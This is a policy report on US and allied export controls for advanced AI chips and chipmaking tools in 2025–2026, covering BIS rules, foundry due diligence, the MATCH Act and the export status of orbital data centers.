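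Pax Silica is a declaration that the State Department launched in December 2025 to build AI supply chains among trusted countries, from minerals and energy to chips and data centers. Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea were among the early signatories, and Qatar, the UAE and India joined in early 2026. The signatories intend to reduce their dependence on suppliers that could coerce them, protect sensitive technology and coordinate investment. The declaration is not legally binding, and it contains no chip quotas or license exceptions.

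Joining Pax Silica doesn't change the license requirement. Singapore was one of the first to sign, and 11 months later BIS put it on the list of five countries with an unacceptable risk of diversion. The November 2026 rule also restored the requirement for the D:4 countries, including the UAE, without an exception for Pax Silica members. Signing may help a government get its complaints heard in Washington, but its companies still have to apply for licenses.

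### What a data center builder needs now

The table shows how an order for 4,000 B200s would be treated under the Diffusion Rule, had BIS enforced it, and under the present rules. It assumes that the buyer has no Chinese parent, is not on the Entity List and will not rent a significant volume of computing power to Chinese companies. The order comes to 144 million TPP, about 18 percent of one country's allocation under the Diffusion Rule.

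| Buyer and site | Diffusion Rule | Since November 19, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| French company in France | Certification | No license |
| Polish company in Poland | License or validated status | No license |
| Malaysian company in Malaysia | License or validated status | License |
| American company in Malaysia | License or validated status | No license, but reports to BIS |
| Emirati company in the UAE | License or validated status | License |
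| American company in the UAE | License or validated status | License |

Poland gained the most from the change. The last row reflects the exclusion for US-headquartered companies, which applies only to the five countries added in November. An American cloud company can equip a site in Johor if its supplier files reports, but the supplier needs a license to provide the same servers in Abu Dhabi. Gayed describes the reports as monthly, with the first cycle starting on December 1, 2026.

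The French and Polish buyers have to answer their supplier's questions about owners and users, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's limit on renting to Chinese companies applies to them too. Without a license, the Polish company can rent no more than about 333 of its 4,000 B200s to Chinese companies.

The Malaysian and Emirati buyers need all of that and an approved application. BIS's old questions about validated end users suggest that the application should explain who owns the chips, who controls the building and the user accounts, who the customers are, and how the operator will keep everyone else out. The weak point is usually an arrangement involving several companies. A chip owner might promise BIS strict control over user accounts that a separate cloud company manages, then discover at the first audit that it has no right to see the login records. It should obtain that right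 in the contract before making the promise.

The builder also has to allow for a licensing delay that an American competitor next door in Johor does not face. Suppose the builder borrows $150 million at 8 percent to pay for the servers and the building before the license arrives. Each month of waiting costs $1 million in interest, and the chips get closer to being out of date.

### How the five countries responded

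Singapore was the first to respond, with a government spokesperson calling it "a trusted international business hub" and saying that it did not condone companies using their association with Singapore to get around other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). The ministries responsible for digital development and for trade were studying the details, according to AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026). Singapore also said it was in contact with the US authorities. It did not threaten to retaliate or to buy elsewhere, which makes sense for a country that depends on trade and wants to get off the list.

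The responses of Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil are less well documented. Malaysia had tried to head off such a rule by requiring companies, from July 2025, to hold a permit and notify the government 30 days before exporting or transshipping advanced American AI chips. The requirement does not restrict Chinese companies from renting the chips inside Malaysia, and BIS evidently did not consider it sufficient.

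The rule's timing may have been as awkward for the Southeast Asian governments as its content. BIS released it just as Trump left to meet Xi Jinping, according to The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026), so its effect on them competed for attention with US-China relations. Their data center industries had been growing quickly, partly because of Chinese demand, and CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* (2026) treated the consequences for that growth as the main open question.

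BIS's threat to penalize countries that tolerate evasion gives these governments some reason to cooperate. But BIS's summary of the rule includes no standard for removing a country from the list, so Malaysia cannot know whether tighter permits, more inspections or a new law on cloud customers would be enough.

### Binding partners or driving them away

Supporters of conditions argue that partners accept them because American chips are better and more plentiful. G42, their best example, once had close ties with Chinese technology companies, including Huawei, and Washington pressed it to cut them. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times in December 2023 that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. Four months later, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 under a security agreement backed by the US and UAE governments. G42 gave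 up Chinese hardware to get American hardware before anyone had offered it 35,000 Blackwell chips.

Once a country has built on Nvidia's chips, switching to another supplier is expensive. Its engineers know Nvidia's software, its programs run on that software, and the country will want newer chips within about five years. Washington can then make each new generation of chips conditional on the country keeping the promises it made to get the last one, especially if deliveries are approved in stages. The small approvals of November 2025 fit that approach, whether or not the administration intended this.

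Opponents reply that the same dependence frightens partners. A Malaysian company that began planning a data center in December 2024 could buy advanced chips without a license. A month later it faced a national quota. The quota was gone by May 2025, but in November 2026 the company needed a license. It might accept slower Chinese chips in exchange for a supplier whose government doesn't interfere with it, although China has also used export restrictions to pressure other countries.

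Malaysia provided a brief test of this argument in May 2025, when a deputy minister announced that the country would run a national AI project on Huawei's Ascend chips, with 3,000 of them by 2026. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser at the time, took the announcement as proof that rescinding the Diffusion Rule had been right. The minister's office withdrew the statement a day later, and Huawei said it had not sold any Ascend chips in Malaysia. The episode shows real interest in an alternative to American chips, but also how few chips Huawei had to sell and how exposed Malaysia felt to American displeasure. BIS had warned the week before that using Ascend chips anywhere might violate US export rules, since Huawei had probably made them with American technology.

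Limited supply was the main obstacle to Huawei replacing American chips abroad. The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, most of them for customers in China. The proposed American deal with the UAE alone was for 500,000 better chips a year. As long as Huawei's supply remains so much smaller, a partner that rejects American conditions will get few AI chips.

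Domestic computing is the more realistic response for now, though it can mean owning data centers or also making the chips inside them. The European Union plans several "gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced AI chips each. These would give European governments control over the buildings and their customers, but at least the first ones will almost certainly run on American processors. A country can have its own data centers within a few years, but designing and manufacturing a competitive chip takes far longer and requires equipment from the few companies that the United States and its allies already control.

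The exclusion for American companies makes that wish for control more urgent in the five countries. Gayed welcomes it for openly favoring US-headquartered firms. In Indonesia or Brazil, it puts the national telecom company behind its American competitors. The telecom company and its competitors would all be buying from Nvidia, so the exclusion doesn't directly favor Chinese chips. But a government that wants computing power under its own law would have to rent it from a foreign company or wait, and a Chinese supplier with spare chips would approach that kind of customer first.

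## Controlling chips and chipmaking tools made in allied countries

Nvidia designs the H200 in California, but most of the companies that turn the design into a chip are in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. Each works under its own government's export laws. The United States tries to control what they sell to China by applying its own law to some foreign-made goods and by pressing allied governments to adopt similar controls.

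### One chip and five governments

Nvidia sends the finished H200 design to TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC prints the finest layers with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use light to project the circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, with mirrors from Germany and a light source from San Diego. Japanese machines coat the wafers with light-sensitive chemicals, which also come mainly from Japan. TSMC then mounts the processor beside six stacks of high-bandwidth memory. South Korea's SK Hynix is the leading supplier of this memory.

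| Stage | Leading companies | Home government | What that government could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia | United States | Transfer of the design to Taiwan |
| Lithography | ASML | Netherlands | New machines, spare parts and software |
| Coating machines and chemicals | Tokyo Electron, JSR | Japan | New machines and supplies of chemicals |
| Memory | SK Hynix | South Korea | Memory stacks on their way to Taiwan |
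| Fabrication and packaging | TSMC | Taiwan | Finished chips leaving Taiwan |

These powers take effect at different speeds. Taiwan could hold back a shipment of H200s the same day. A Dutch ban on new machines would leave TSMC's existing ones running, so it would limit production only later. Restrictions on chemicals would fall somewhere in between because a plant uses them up continuously. In July 2019, during a political dispute, Japan began requiring individual licenses for three chipmaking materials going to South Korea, and Korean chipmakers had to look for other supplies.

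The disagreements are mainly about tools that Chinese companies could use to make their own chips, and also about finished chips for Chinese buyers. None of these governments has much reason to stop H200 shipments to the United States.

### The foreign direct product rule

The foreign direct product rule can bring an item under the EAR because of how it was made, even if it has no American parts. BIS has written several versions of the rule, each with a product test and a test based on the destination or the companies involved. An item meets the product test if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or of a plant whose essential equipment is itself such a product. If an item meets both tests, the seller has to check whether the sale needs a US license.

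Suppose a British company designs an accelerator with a TPP of 10,000, TSMC makes it in Taiwan, and a company in Shanghai orders 1,000. The production line includes American etching and deposition machines, so the chips meet the product test. They also meet the destination test, which for advanced computing items covers shipments to any country. TSMC therefore needs a US license to ship to Shanghai. BIS would review the application with a presumption of denial because the chips would ship from a third country.

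If the order came from a German company in Munich, TSMC would normally need no license. But the chips would still be subject to the EAR, so the German company would need a license to resell them to a Malaysian company in Malaysia. A chip from a plant that used no American technology, software or equipment would not meet the product test, but few if any plants outside China can make advanced chips without them.

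In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) extended this approach to chipmaking tools through two new versions of the rule. One covers the most sensitive tools when the seller knows they are going to Macau or a D:5 country. The other covers a much wider range of equipment, but only in deals involving companies marked "footnote 5" on the Entity List because of their role, or potential role, in making advanced chips.

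A tool meets the product test if it contains even one chip made on American equipment. BIS concluded that American equipment is so common in chip plants that any chip inside a tool is a red flag, a warning sign that the seller must resolve before shipping. Nearly every modern tool contains a chip, so in practice the seller has to show why the rule does not apply.

### The *de minimis* rule

Under the *de minimis* rule, the seller divides the value of the controlled American content by the price of the finished item. American content counts as controlled if it would need a license when shipped to the same destination on its own. The threshold is usually 25 percent, including for China, but it is 10 percent for a few countries, such as Iran.

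Suppose a South Korean company sells a $10 million deposition machine with $3 million of American parts to a plant in China. If $1 million of those parts could go to China without a license, only the other $2 million counts. That is 20 percent of the machine's price, so the *de minimis* rule leaves the machine outside the EAR. If all the American parts would need a license for Iran, the share for an Iranian buyer would be 30 percent, three times the threshold for Iran.

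BIS removed the threshold for the most sensitive tools in December 2024. If the Korean machine is one of these and is going to China, a single $50 American chip can bring the whole $10 million machine under US control. The chip only has to appear in the control list's categories for electronics, computers or telecommunications.

The two rules apply separately, which often causes mistakes. A machine with no American parts can still meet the foreign direct product rule if its chips come from a foreign plant with American equipment. A toolmaker that replaces its American parts and calculates an American share of zero might wrongly conclude that it can ship freely.

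### Which allies are exempt

If a Japanese company built the same machine in Japan, it would need no US license to ship it to China. BIS exempted more than 30 countries from the new tool requirements, including Japan, the Netherlands, Germany and Britain. It left out South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Israel and Malaysia.

The Bureau of Industry and Security explained that the exempt governments belong to multilateral export control groups and have the legal authority to control the key tools themselves. The main group is the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members coordinate their controls on weapons and dual-use goods. Taiwan is not a member, which explains why the bureau did not exempt it. But the bureau's explanation doesn't fully account for the omission of South Korea, which is a member. A likelier reason is that South Korea had not adopted strict tool controls of its own, as Japan and the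 Netherlands had in 2023.

A country can still gain an exemption for the most sensitive tools by adopting equivalent controls. South Korea can therefore either license its own toolmakers' sales to China or leave that licensing to the United States.

The exemption also depends on ownership. A company in Japan cannot use it for the most sensitive tools if its ultimate parent is headquartered in China. For sales to footnote 5 companies, the license requirement can also depend on where the toolmaker is headquartered. If a Dutch and a Korean company both make tools in Singapore, the Korean company needs a US license for a long list of equipment, while the Dutch company needs one only for tools under entry 3B993. BIS reduced the effect on competition by promising case-by-case review when an equivalent foreign tool needs no US license.

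### What the allied governments control

The Dutch government has never let ASML ship an EUV machine to China. In September 2023 it began requiring licenses for ASML's more advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, an older type that can still make fairly advanced chips if the chipmaker exposes each layer several times. A month later, BIS set the *de minimis* threshold to zero for two DUV models that the Dutch rules did not cover, the 1970i and 1980i, and so claimed control over shipments of them to advanced Chinese plants. In September 2024, the Netherlands added both models to its controls, and ASML began applying to The Hague instead of Washington for licenses to export them. The Netherlands extended its controls to more measuring and inspection equipment in April 2025.

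Japan has required export licenses for 23 types of chipmaking equipment since July 2023. The list covers cleaning, deposition, etching, lithography and inspection tools, so in some areas it is broader than the Dutch one. The requirement applies to most of the world, with a simpler procedure for sales to a few dozen friendly countries. The rules do not mention China, which let Japan tighten its controls without openly joining an American campaign.

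Taiwan's controls focus on its own companies and their know-how. It restricts their investment in advanced chip plants in China, and in June 2025 it added Huawei and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, to its list of buyers that Taiwanese companies need a permit to supply. South Korea mostly follows the multilateral control lists and requires government approval to transfer certain "national core technologies", including advanced memory processes. When a Korean company ships standalone high-bandwidth memory to China, the US control, which applies through the foreign direct product rule, is usually stricter than South Korea's.

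US and allied controls differ most on support for machines that Chinese plants already have. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted its citizens and companies from supporting advanced chip production in China, and American toolmakers withdrew engineers from some plants within days. The Netherlands and Japan require export licenses for certain parts and software but have not restricted their engineers' work as broadly.

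Capstone's *The US' Unprecedented Threat to Foreign Semiconductor Firms* points out that chipmaking tools need frequent and complex maintenance, so restricting maintenance could degrade the equipment China already has. If a lack of parts cut a machine's working time from 90 percent to 60 percent, its output would fall by a third. According to the consultancy, the Biden administration pressed allies hard to restrict maintenance but did not get full agreement.

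In December 2024, BIS created a license exception for certain listed plants in China that do not make advanced chips. One company was eligible at first. A supplier may sell such a plant older types of equipment if it notifies BIS 45 days in advance, reports the installation within 30 days and confirms each year that the plant is not using the equipment for advanced chips. The supplier may not use the exception to maintain the most advanced tools the plant already owns.

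Violations involving tools often begin with a buyer that understates how advanced its plant is. BIS tells sellers to be suspicious when a plant that makes only older chips orders equipment for advanced ones, when a distributor with no factory orders a machine that the maker normally customizes, or when a new customer has the same senior engineers as a listed company. BIS also warns about connected buildings. If wafers can pass between an older plant and an advanced one, it treats them as a single facility unless the seller can show otherwise.

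### Allied plants inside China

Samsung makes flash memory in Xi'an, SK Hynix has plants in Wuxi and Dalian, and TSMC makes older types of chips in Nanjing. These plants depend on American tools, so a Korean company needs US government permission to keep its own factory supplied.

BIS gave the companies temporary permissions when it introduced the 2022 controls. It later designated the Samsung and SK Hynix plants as validated end users, and then TSMC's. At the end of August 2025, BIS announced that Samsung and SK Hynix would lose this status on December 31. It expected the change to add about 1,000 license applications a year. It said it would let the plants keep operating but would not license equipment to expand or upgrade them. TSMC lost its status on the same date.

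Just before and after the deadline, Reuters reported that all three companies had received annual licenses covering 2026. The licenses avoided an interruption, but Washington can reconsider each year, and the companies need new permission for 2027. Tool orders can take more than a year to fill, so a plant manager may have to order equipment without knowing whether it can be delivered. PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* (2026) reported a further withdrawal of privileges, effective November 23, 2026.

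The United States has a reasonable case for limiting upgrades to foreign-owned chip plants in China. Local engineers gain skills by working at an advanced plant, and Beijing could take control of it in a crisis. But if a Korean plant there becomes outdated, its customers may turn to Chinese memory makers.

### How TSMC made chips for Huawei

In 2020, BIS cut Huawei off from TSMC with a version of the foreign direct product rule written for Huawei. In October 2024, the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart one of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips and found a processor die that TSMC had made.

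TSMC found that a chip it had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer linked to the cryptocurrency hardware company Bitmain, matched the one in Huawei's Ascend. It informed the US government and stopped shipping to Sophgo, which denied having any business relationship with Huawei. CSIS later reported that TSMC had made more than two million of the dies and that Huawei had them. In April 2025, Reuters reported that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more.

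TSMC's customer was not on the Entity List at the time. TSMC made the silicon, but the customer provided the design and described its purpose. The first public evidence came when a private company examined a finished product, and by then Huawei already had the dies.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) described this weakness in general terms when it published the foundry due diligence rule on January 16, 2025. A foundry is a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. Its contracts may forbid it to analyze a customer's design file, and it may be unable to tell from the file how the chip will perform. In 2023, BIS had told foundries to investigate products with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. It now found that chips with fewer transistors could exceed the 3A090 limits. A customer could also have another company package several dies into a more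 powerful product after they left the foundry.

That same month, BIS added 16 companies, including Sophgo, to the Entity List. Fourteen were in China and two in Singapore. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) treats these listings and the foundry rule as one package.

### The foundry presumption

Since January 31, 2025, foundries and packaging companies have had to presume that a logic chip made with a 16- or 14-nanometer process, or a more advanced one, belongs in 3A090.a and is meant for data centers. The original rule gave them three ways to overcome this presumption.

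The easiest route requires the chip's designer to be approved or authorized. BIS named more than 30 approved designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple, MediaTek and Sony. Other designers could count as "authorized" if they were headquartered in Taiwan or a partner country, had no ultimate parent in China and gave the foundry information about themselves and their chips. The foundry passes this information to BIS every quarter, with answers to questions such as whether a freight company is listed as the final destination. The designer's own figures for TPP and performance density then determine the chip's classification.

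For other designers, the foundry could package the chip itself outside Macau and the D:5 countries and attest that the finished product had fewer than 30 billion transistors. Alternatively, one of 24 approved packaging companies could package it and attest to the same thing. The limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029, but only for products without high-bandwidth memory.

The count is an estimate that the manufacturer can make without seeing the design. The manufacturer multiplies each die's area by the number of transistors the process fits into a square millimeter, then adds up the results for all the dies in the package. A typical 7-nanometer process fits about 91 million transistors per square millimeter, so 30 billion take up roughly 330 square millimeters. A single 200-square-millimeter die would pass with about 18 billion transistors, but two in the same package would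 fail with about 36 billion, so the test depends on who does the packaging.

A chip with few transistors can still exceed the 3A090 limits. A quarter of an H100 would have only about 20 billion transistors, but its performance density would still put it in 3A090.a. BIS considered it "very unlikely" that a product under the transistor limit would be an advanced AI chip, which seems too optimistic when a customer deliberately designs small ones. A chip that passes the transistor test is no longer presumed to be controlled, but a foundry that knows it exceeds the performance limits must still treat it as controlled.

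### How the November 2026 rule narrowed the exits

The new rule removes both transistor-count routes for designers located in D:1, D:4 or D:5 countries, or in the five countries it added to the license requirement. It also removes them for designers whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these countries. Only the designer route remains, according to Korean technology reporter 이 (2026) in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*.

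| Designer | Before November 19, 2026 | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Approved | Approved |
| French start-up | Authorized status or transistor count | No change until the end of 2026 |
| Singapore start-up with no Chinese owner | Transistor count or approved status | Approved status |
| Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company | Transistor count | No route |

The change closes a loophole for small dies. Previously, a Chinese company could set up a designer in Southeast Asia, keep each product below 30 billion transistors and order it from a Taiwanese or Korean foundry. But the change also affects harmless products. If a Beijing company designs a car chip with five billion transistors, TSMC can no longer use the low count to overcome the presumption, and companies headquartered in China cannot become approved designers. TSMC would have to apply for a license to deliver the chip to China.

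Smaller chip designers without approved status were reportedly the main users of the transistor-count routes. Six of the 24 approved packaging companies are Korean, including Samsung, so Korean companies risk losing orders from customers that have no connection to China.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) extended the deadline for designers in partner countries to seek approved status from April 13 to December 31, 2026. After that date, a designer that has applied can count as authorized for 180 days. If the French start-up applies on December 31, its status lasts until June 29, 2027. If BIS has not approved it by then, its foundry must resume counting transistors.

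A foundry can still be deceived about who designed a chip. A Chinese company could pay a genuine start-up in an unaffected partner country to submit the design under the start-up's name. The foundry should be suspicious if the start-up has few engineers for such a complex chip, pays well above the usual price, or asks for delivery to a company that has no obvious use for it.

### The MATCH Act

Congress is considering a bill that would make the tool controls much stricter and pressure allies to adopt them. The House version dates from April 2, 2026, and the Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on April 22, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026).

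The bill's committee text (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would give US agencies 90 days after enactment to identify the most important "chokepoint" tools and the chip plants that warrant controls. The agencies would repeat the review every year for five years. Allies would have 150 days to match US restrictions on selling and servicing advanced tools in China. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to apply US controls to their companies' equipment (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The bill would cover more of ASML's DUV machines and restrict maintenance of those already in China.

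The bill would also apply controls to whole companies as well as individual plants. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* names Huawei, SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. Lawmakers worry that such companies buy machines for older plants and later move them to advanced ones. A company-wide control would make that harder, but toolmakers would lose sales to plants that really do make older chips.

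Supporters have attached the bill to the annual defense bill, which Congress hopes to pass before the end of 2026. Senator Ruben Gallego has said the proposal is too broad and needs changes first. If lawmakers cannot agree on changes in time, they may postpone the proposal until 2027, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026), published on December 8. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, planned to spend two days in Washington that week arguing against it.

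### Pressure or agreement

The sponsors argue that the present arrangement is unfair to American companies. An American toolmaker that obeys a stricter rule may lose the sale to a Japanese competitor, and China still gets its machine. Senator Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, said in a statement, "This status quo puts American companies last" (Office of Senator Ricketts, 2026). He also argued that Chinese buyers easily evade controls on individual companies by using front companies. Democratic Senator Andy Kim, who leads the bill with him, emphasized its role in strengthening diplomacy with allies.

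The Dutch foreign ministry says extraterritorial measures are "unacceptable between partners" because each country should set its own export rules. The EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, also wants allies to agree on restrictions through consultation. Stanciuc puts China's share of ASML's 2025 revenue at nearly a third, and IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the sales at risk at up to $9 billion.

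ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that limiting sales would push Chinese companies to develop their own tools faster. That is probably true for the simpler machines, but the existing controls already give China a strong reason to develop all of them. Even a generous supply of DUV machines would probably not persuade Beijing to depend on ASML permanently. His argument is stronger for limits on maintenance, because a Chinese plant that can no longer get its Dutch machines repaired has to find a domestic replacement immediately.

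The case of the 1970i and 1980i machines suggests that pressure and negotiation can work together. The United States applied its own rule, and the Dutch government took over the licensing less than a year later. The United States got a control on the machines, and the Dutch government got authority over its own company. But the case involved only two models, and the Dutch government had already agreed to restrict similar ones. The MATCH Act covers far more equipment, sets a public deadline and leaves less room for a compromise on servicing.

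ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* warns that putting the controls into a statute would make them almost impossible to change. Supporters see that as an advantage because a president could not trade the controls away in talks with Beijing. But an agreement between allies and BIS might no longer be enough to correct a mistake.

The United States has power over ASML because the company makes its EUV light sources in California and could not replace them quickly. Over a longer period, the threat of US restrictions gives every foreign toolmaker a reason to use fewer American parts. BIS can fine ASML or cut it off from its American suppliers, but it depends on Dutch customs officers and prosecutors to inspect shipments and investigate companies in the Netherlands.

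## Putting AI chips into orbit

The controls described so far apply when a chip moves from one country to another or changes hands inside one. A satellite in orbit is not in any country, and US law does not count a launch as an export. An American company can therefore launch a chip from Florida without a BIS license, even if the chip exceeds the 3A090 limits. It may still need a license to send a satellite to a foreign launch site, to explain the design to foreign partners, or to sell the satellite once it is in space.

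### What is in orbit and what companies plan

An orbital data center is one or more satellites carrying AI chips that do computing work for customers. Its main attraction is power, because solar panels in some orbits get almost constant sunlight.

The first projects were small. The American start-up Starcloud launched an H100 on November 2, 2025, in a satellite weighing about 60 kilograms, and used it to train a small language model on the works of Shakespeare. That one chip would take almost 8,000 years to complete the earlier example's training run of 10²⁶ operations.

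Google announced Project Suncatcher the same week. It planned to work with the satellite company Planet to launch two prototype satellites carrying its own AI chips, called TPUs, by early 2027. Google rates the Trillium generation of TPUs at 918 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of 14,688, well within the range 3A090.a covers.

In March 2026, Nvidia announced Space-1, a satellite module built around its Rubin chip, and advertised up to 25 times the H100's inference performance. The ratio seems to compare Rubin's 4-bit inference rate, 50,000 trillion operations a second, with the H100's 8-bit rate of about 1,979 trillion. TPP adjusts for bit length, so by that measure Rubin is only 9 to 13 times as powerful as the H100.

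In China, the company ADA Space and the research institute Zhejiang Lab launched the first 12 of about 2,800 planned satellites in the Three-Body Computing Constellation on May 14, 2025. Together, the 12 can do about 5,000 trillion operations a second. If those are 8-bit operations, that matches the arithmetic capacity of about two and a half H100s. US export controls can affect which chips China puts into such satellites, but not whether it launches them.

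### The FCC's approval of Starmind

SpaceX's plan, called Starmind, is far larger than any of these. On February 4, 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses the radio frequencies that American satellites use, asked for comments on SpaceX's application for up to one million satellites (FCC, 2026). On November 25 it approved part of the application and deferred the rest, according to EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan for Up to 1 Million Orbital Compute Modules* (2026). SpaceX had asked for orbits up to 2,000 kilometers high, but the FCC approved only 500 to 1,002 kilometers. The satellites will be 70 to 75 meters across, according to Szondy's *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (2026).

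The order, numbered DA 26-1273, gives SpaceX until November 25, 2033, to put one satellite into operation. *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* (Smith, 2026) lists the later deadlines: 10 percent of the total by 2035, half by 2038 and all of it by 2040. To get from 10 percent to half on that schedule, SpaceX would have to launch about 365 satellites a day for three years. Under the FCC's usual rules, an operator that misses such deadlines loses the right to launch the remaining satellites, so the approved total is better read as an upper limit than as a forecast.

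SpaceX has separately described a satellite with 100 kilowatts for its AI processors, according to SoftwareSeni's *SpaceX and the Million-Satellite FCC Filing*. That much power would run 50 to 70 of the GB300 processors that the Commerce Department approved for the Gulf. A million such satellites would use 100 gigawatts, 20 times the planned power supply of the Abu Dhabi campus. Blue Origin has applied for another 51,600 satellites, but as of late November the FCC had approved only SpaceX's application.

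The FCC's approval leaves export control questions open. It covers backup and emergency radio links, since the satellites will mainly communicate by laser, and the FCC treated even the effects on astronomy and the environment as outside its jurisdiction. According to Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* (2026), SpaceX must report twice a year how many satellites it has deployed and removed, and how many communicated with Earth. BIS could not learn from those numbers which chips the satellites carry or who uses them.

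### Why a launch is not an export

Under the EAR, launching an item into space is not an export. The regulations define an export as sending an item out of the United States "in any manner", which would otherwise cover a rocket launch, but section 734.18 lists exceptions. The first is "launching a spacecraft, launch vehicle, payload, or other item into space" (Bureau of Industry and Security, *§ 734.18 Activities that are not exports, reexports, or transfers*). The bureau's online edition presents this as the current text, and Morrison Foerster's summary of the November 2026 rule mentions no change to it.

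The exception applies regardless of the type or number of chips, who owns them or where they are launched. A launch from Florida does not count as an export, and a launch from New Zealand does not count as a reexport.

Congress enacted a similar rule in section 50919(f) of title 51 of the US Code, under which a launched payload "is not, because of the launch or reentry, an export or import" for the purposes of any law controlling exports or imports. The provision is part of the Commercial Space Launch Act of 1984. According to Ground Based Space Matters' *ITAR and the FAA's Exclusive Licensing Jurisdiction*, the government had until then licensed commercial launches under its arms export rules because it had no better option. A House committee found that this confused and burdened the first launch companies, and Congress gave responsibility for licensing to a single regulator, now the Federal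 Aviation Administration (FAA).

BIS could remove its own exception at any time, but it can't override the statute, so Congress would probably have to act before BIS could require licenses for launching AI chips from Florida. BIS might have more freedom to require them for launches abroad, because the statute refers to exports and imports but not to reexports or in-country transfers. An operator would counter that Congress wrote the statute to free launches from export law altogether.

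As an exception, the statute counts a payload launched under foreign trade zone procedures as an export for customs entry. These zones are sites on American soil that customs law treats largely as if they were abroad. A satellite builder that brought Taiwanese chips into one might therefore owe no import duty on them, perhaps not even the 25 percent tariff on the H200. The builder would still not need an export license for the launch.

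The statute also covers reentry, but only by providing that a returning payload does not count as an import. BIS's exception mentions only launches. If a capsule carried 50 H200s from Florida into orbit and landed in China, the launch would be exempt, but BIS could argue that the trip as a whole sent the chips from the United States to China.

In 1984, the exemption made sense because a communications satellite was of little use to a foreign government that could not control it. But a customer on the ground can use the chips in an orbital data center almost as if they were in the next building. The Lowy Institute's *The cloud is moving into orbit* argues that orbital computing turns space into a "contested layer of infrastructure". After a launch from Florida, the United States can still regulate the satellite's operator in other ways, so the case for changing the exemption depends on how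 well it does so.

### Arms regulations or the EAR

Before sending a satellite anywhere other than directly into space from US soil, its owner has to find out which of two sets of rules applies. The State Department controls military items through the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) and the US Munitions List. Category XV of that list covers satellites with certain military or intelligence functions. BIS controls most commercial satellites under the EAR, mainly under entry 9A515.

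The set of satellites controlled as munitions has changed several times. In the mid-1990s, engineers from the American companies Hughes and Loral helped investigate failed launches of their satellites on Chinese rockets, and the US government concluded that they had passed on useful missile know-how. The two cases ended in settlements of $32 million and $20 million. Congress put all commercial satellites on the Munitions List from 1999, and in 2013 it let the president take them off. The Department of State's *Amendment to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2014) revised Category XV of the list to describe more precisely which spacecraft should stay on it. Congress kept a ban on sending the satellites taken off the list to China or launching them on Chinese rockets.

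A satellite that carries only AI chips, solar panels and communication links would normally be classified under 9A515. A large telescope, a sensor that tracks other objects or the ability to refuel another satellite may put it on the Munitions List instead, even if its chips are ordinary.

On October 23, 2024, BIS and the State Department published four rules to ease these controls, and Akin Gump's *First Significant Changes in Over a Decade to US Export Controls* sets out their different legal status:

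- A final rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) ended a special license requirement for certain spacecraft, mainly for remote sensing and in-orbit servicing, when they go to Australia, Canada or Britain.
- An interim final rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Administration Regulations* (2024), reduced the requirements for many less sensitive satellite parts going to allies.
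- BIS proposed to take over some spacecraft from the Munitions List and to create a license exception called Commercial Space Activities.
- The State Department proposed matching changes to the ITAR.

The first two took effect at once. The others were still proposals when Daily Journal's *U.S. space export controls* listed them in February 2026. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS and DDTC Announce New Rules to Modernize Space-Related Export Controls*, the proposed exception would cover official space agency programs, space tourism and research, so a commercial data center probably wouldn't qualify. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends Space-Related Export Controls IFR to OMB* (2026) reported that BIS sent a further interim final rule on space exports to the White House budget office for review in June 2026. Exporters should check whether that rule has been issued before relying on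 the 2024 text.

BIS proposed to take over export controls on some spacecraft, including those capable of autonomous collision avoidance, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls Eased for Space-Related Goods*. This matters for large constellations because an operator with 100,000 satellites can hardly steer each one by hand. Until the change becomes final, the operator has to check whether its avoidance system makes the satellites arms under the ITAR.

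### A chip inside a satellite

The chip entries still apply to H100s, and to servers containing them, when they are shipped to a satellite factory. Once they are part of a finished satellite, the satellite's entry normally applies instead. Under a BIS interpretation in section 770.2 of the EAR, the license for a complete machine also covers the parts inside it, as long as they are "normal and usual components" and were not built in to avoid a license requirement.

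If a satellite carried more AI chips than its mission needs, the extra chips would look like smuggled goods. Fifty chips are normal in an orbital data center but would be suspicious in a weather satellite that needs only one.

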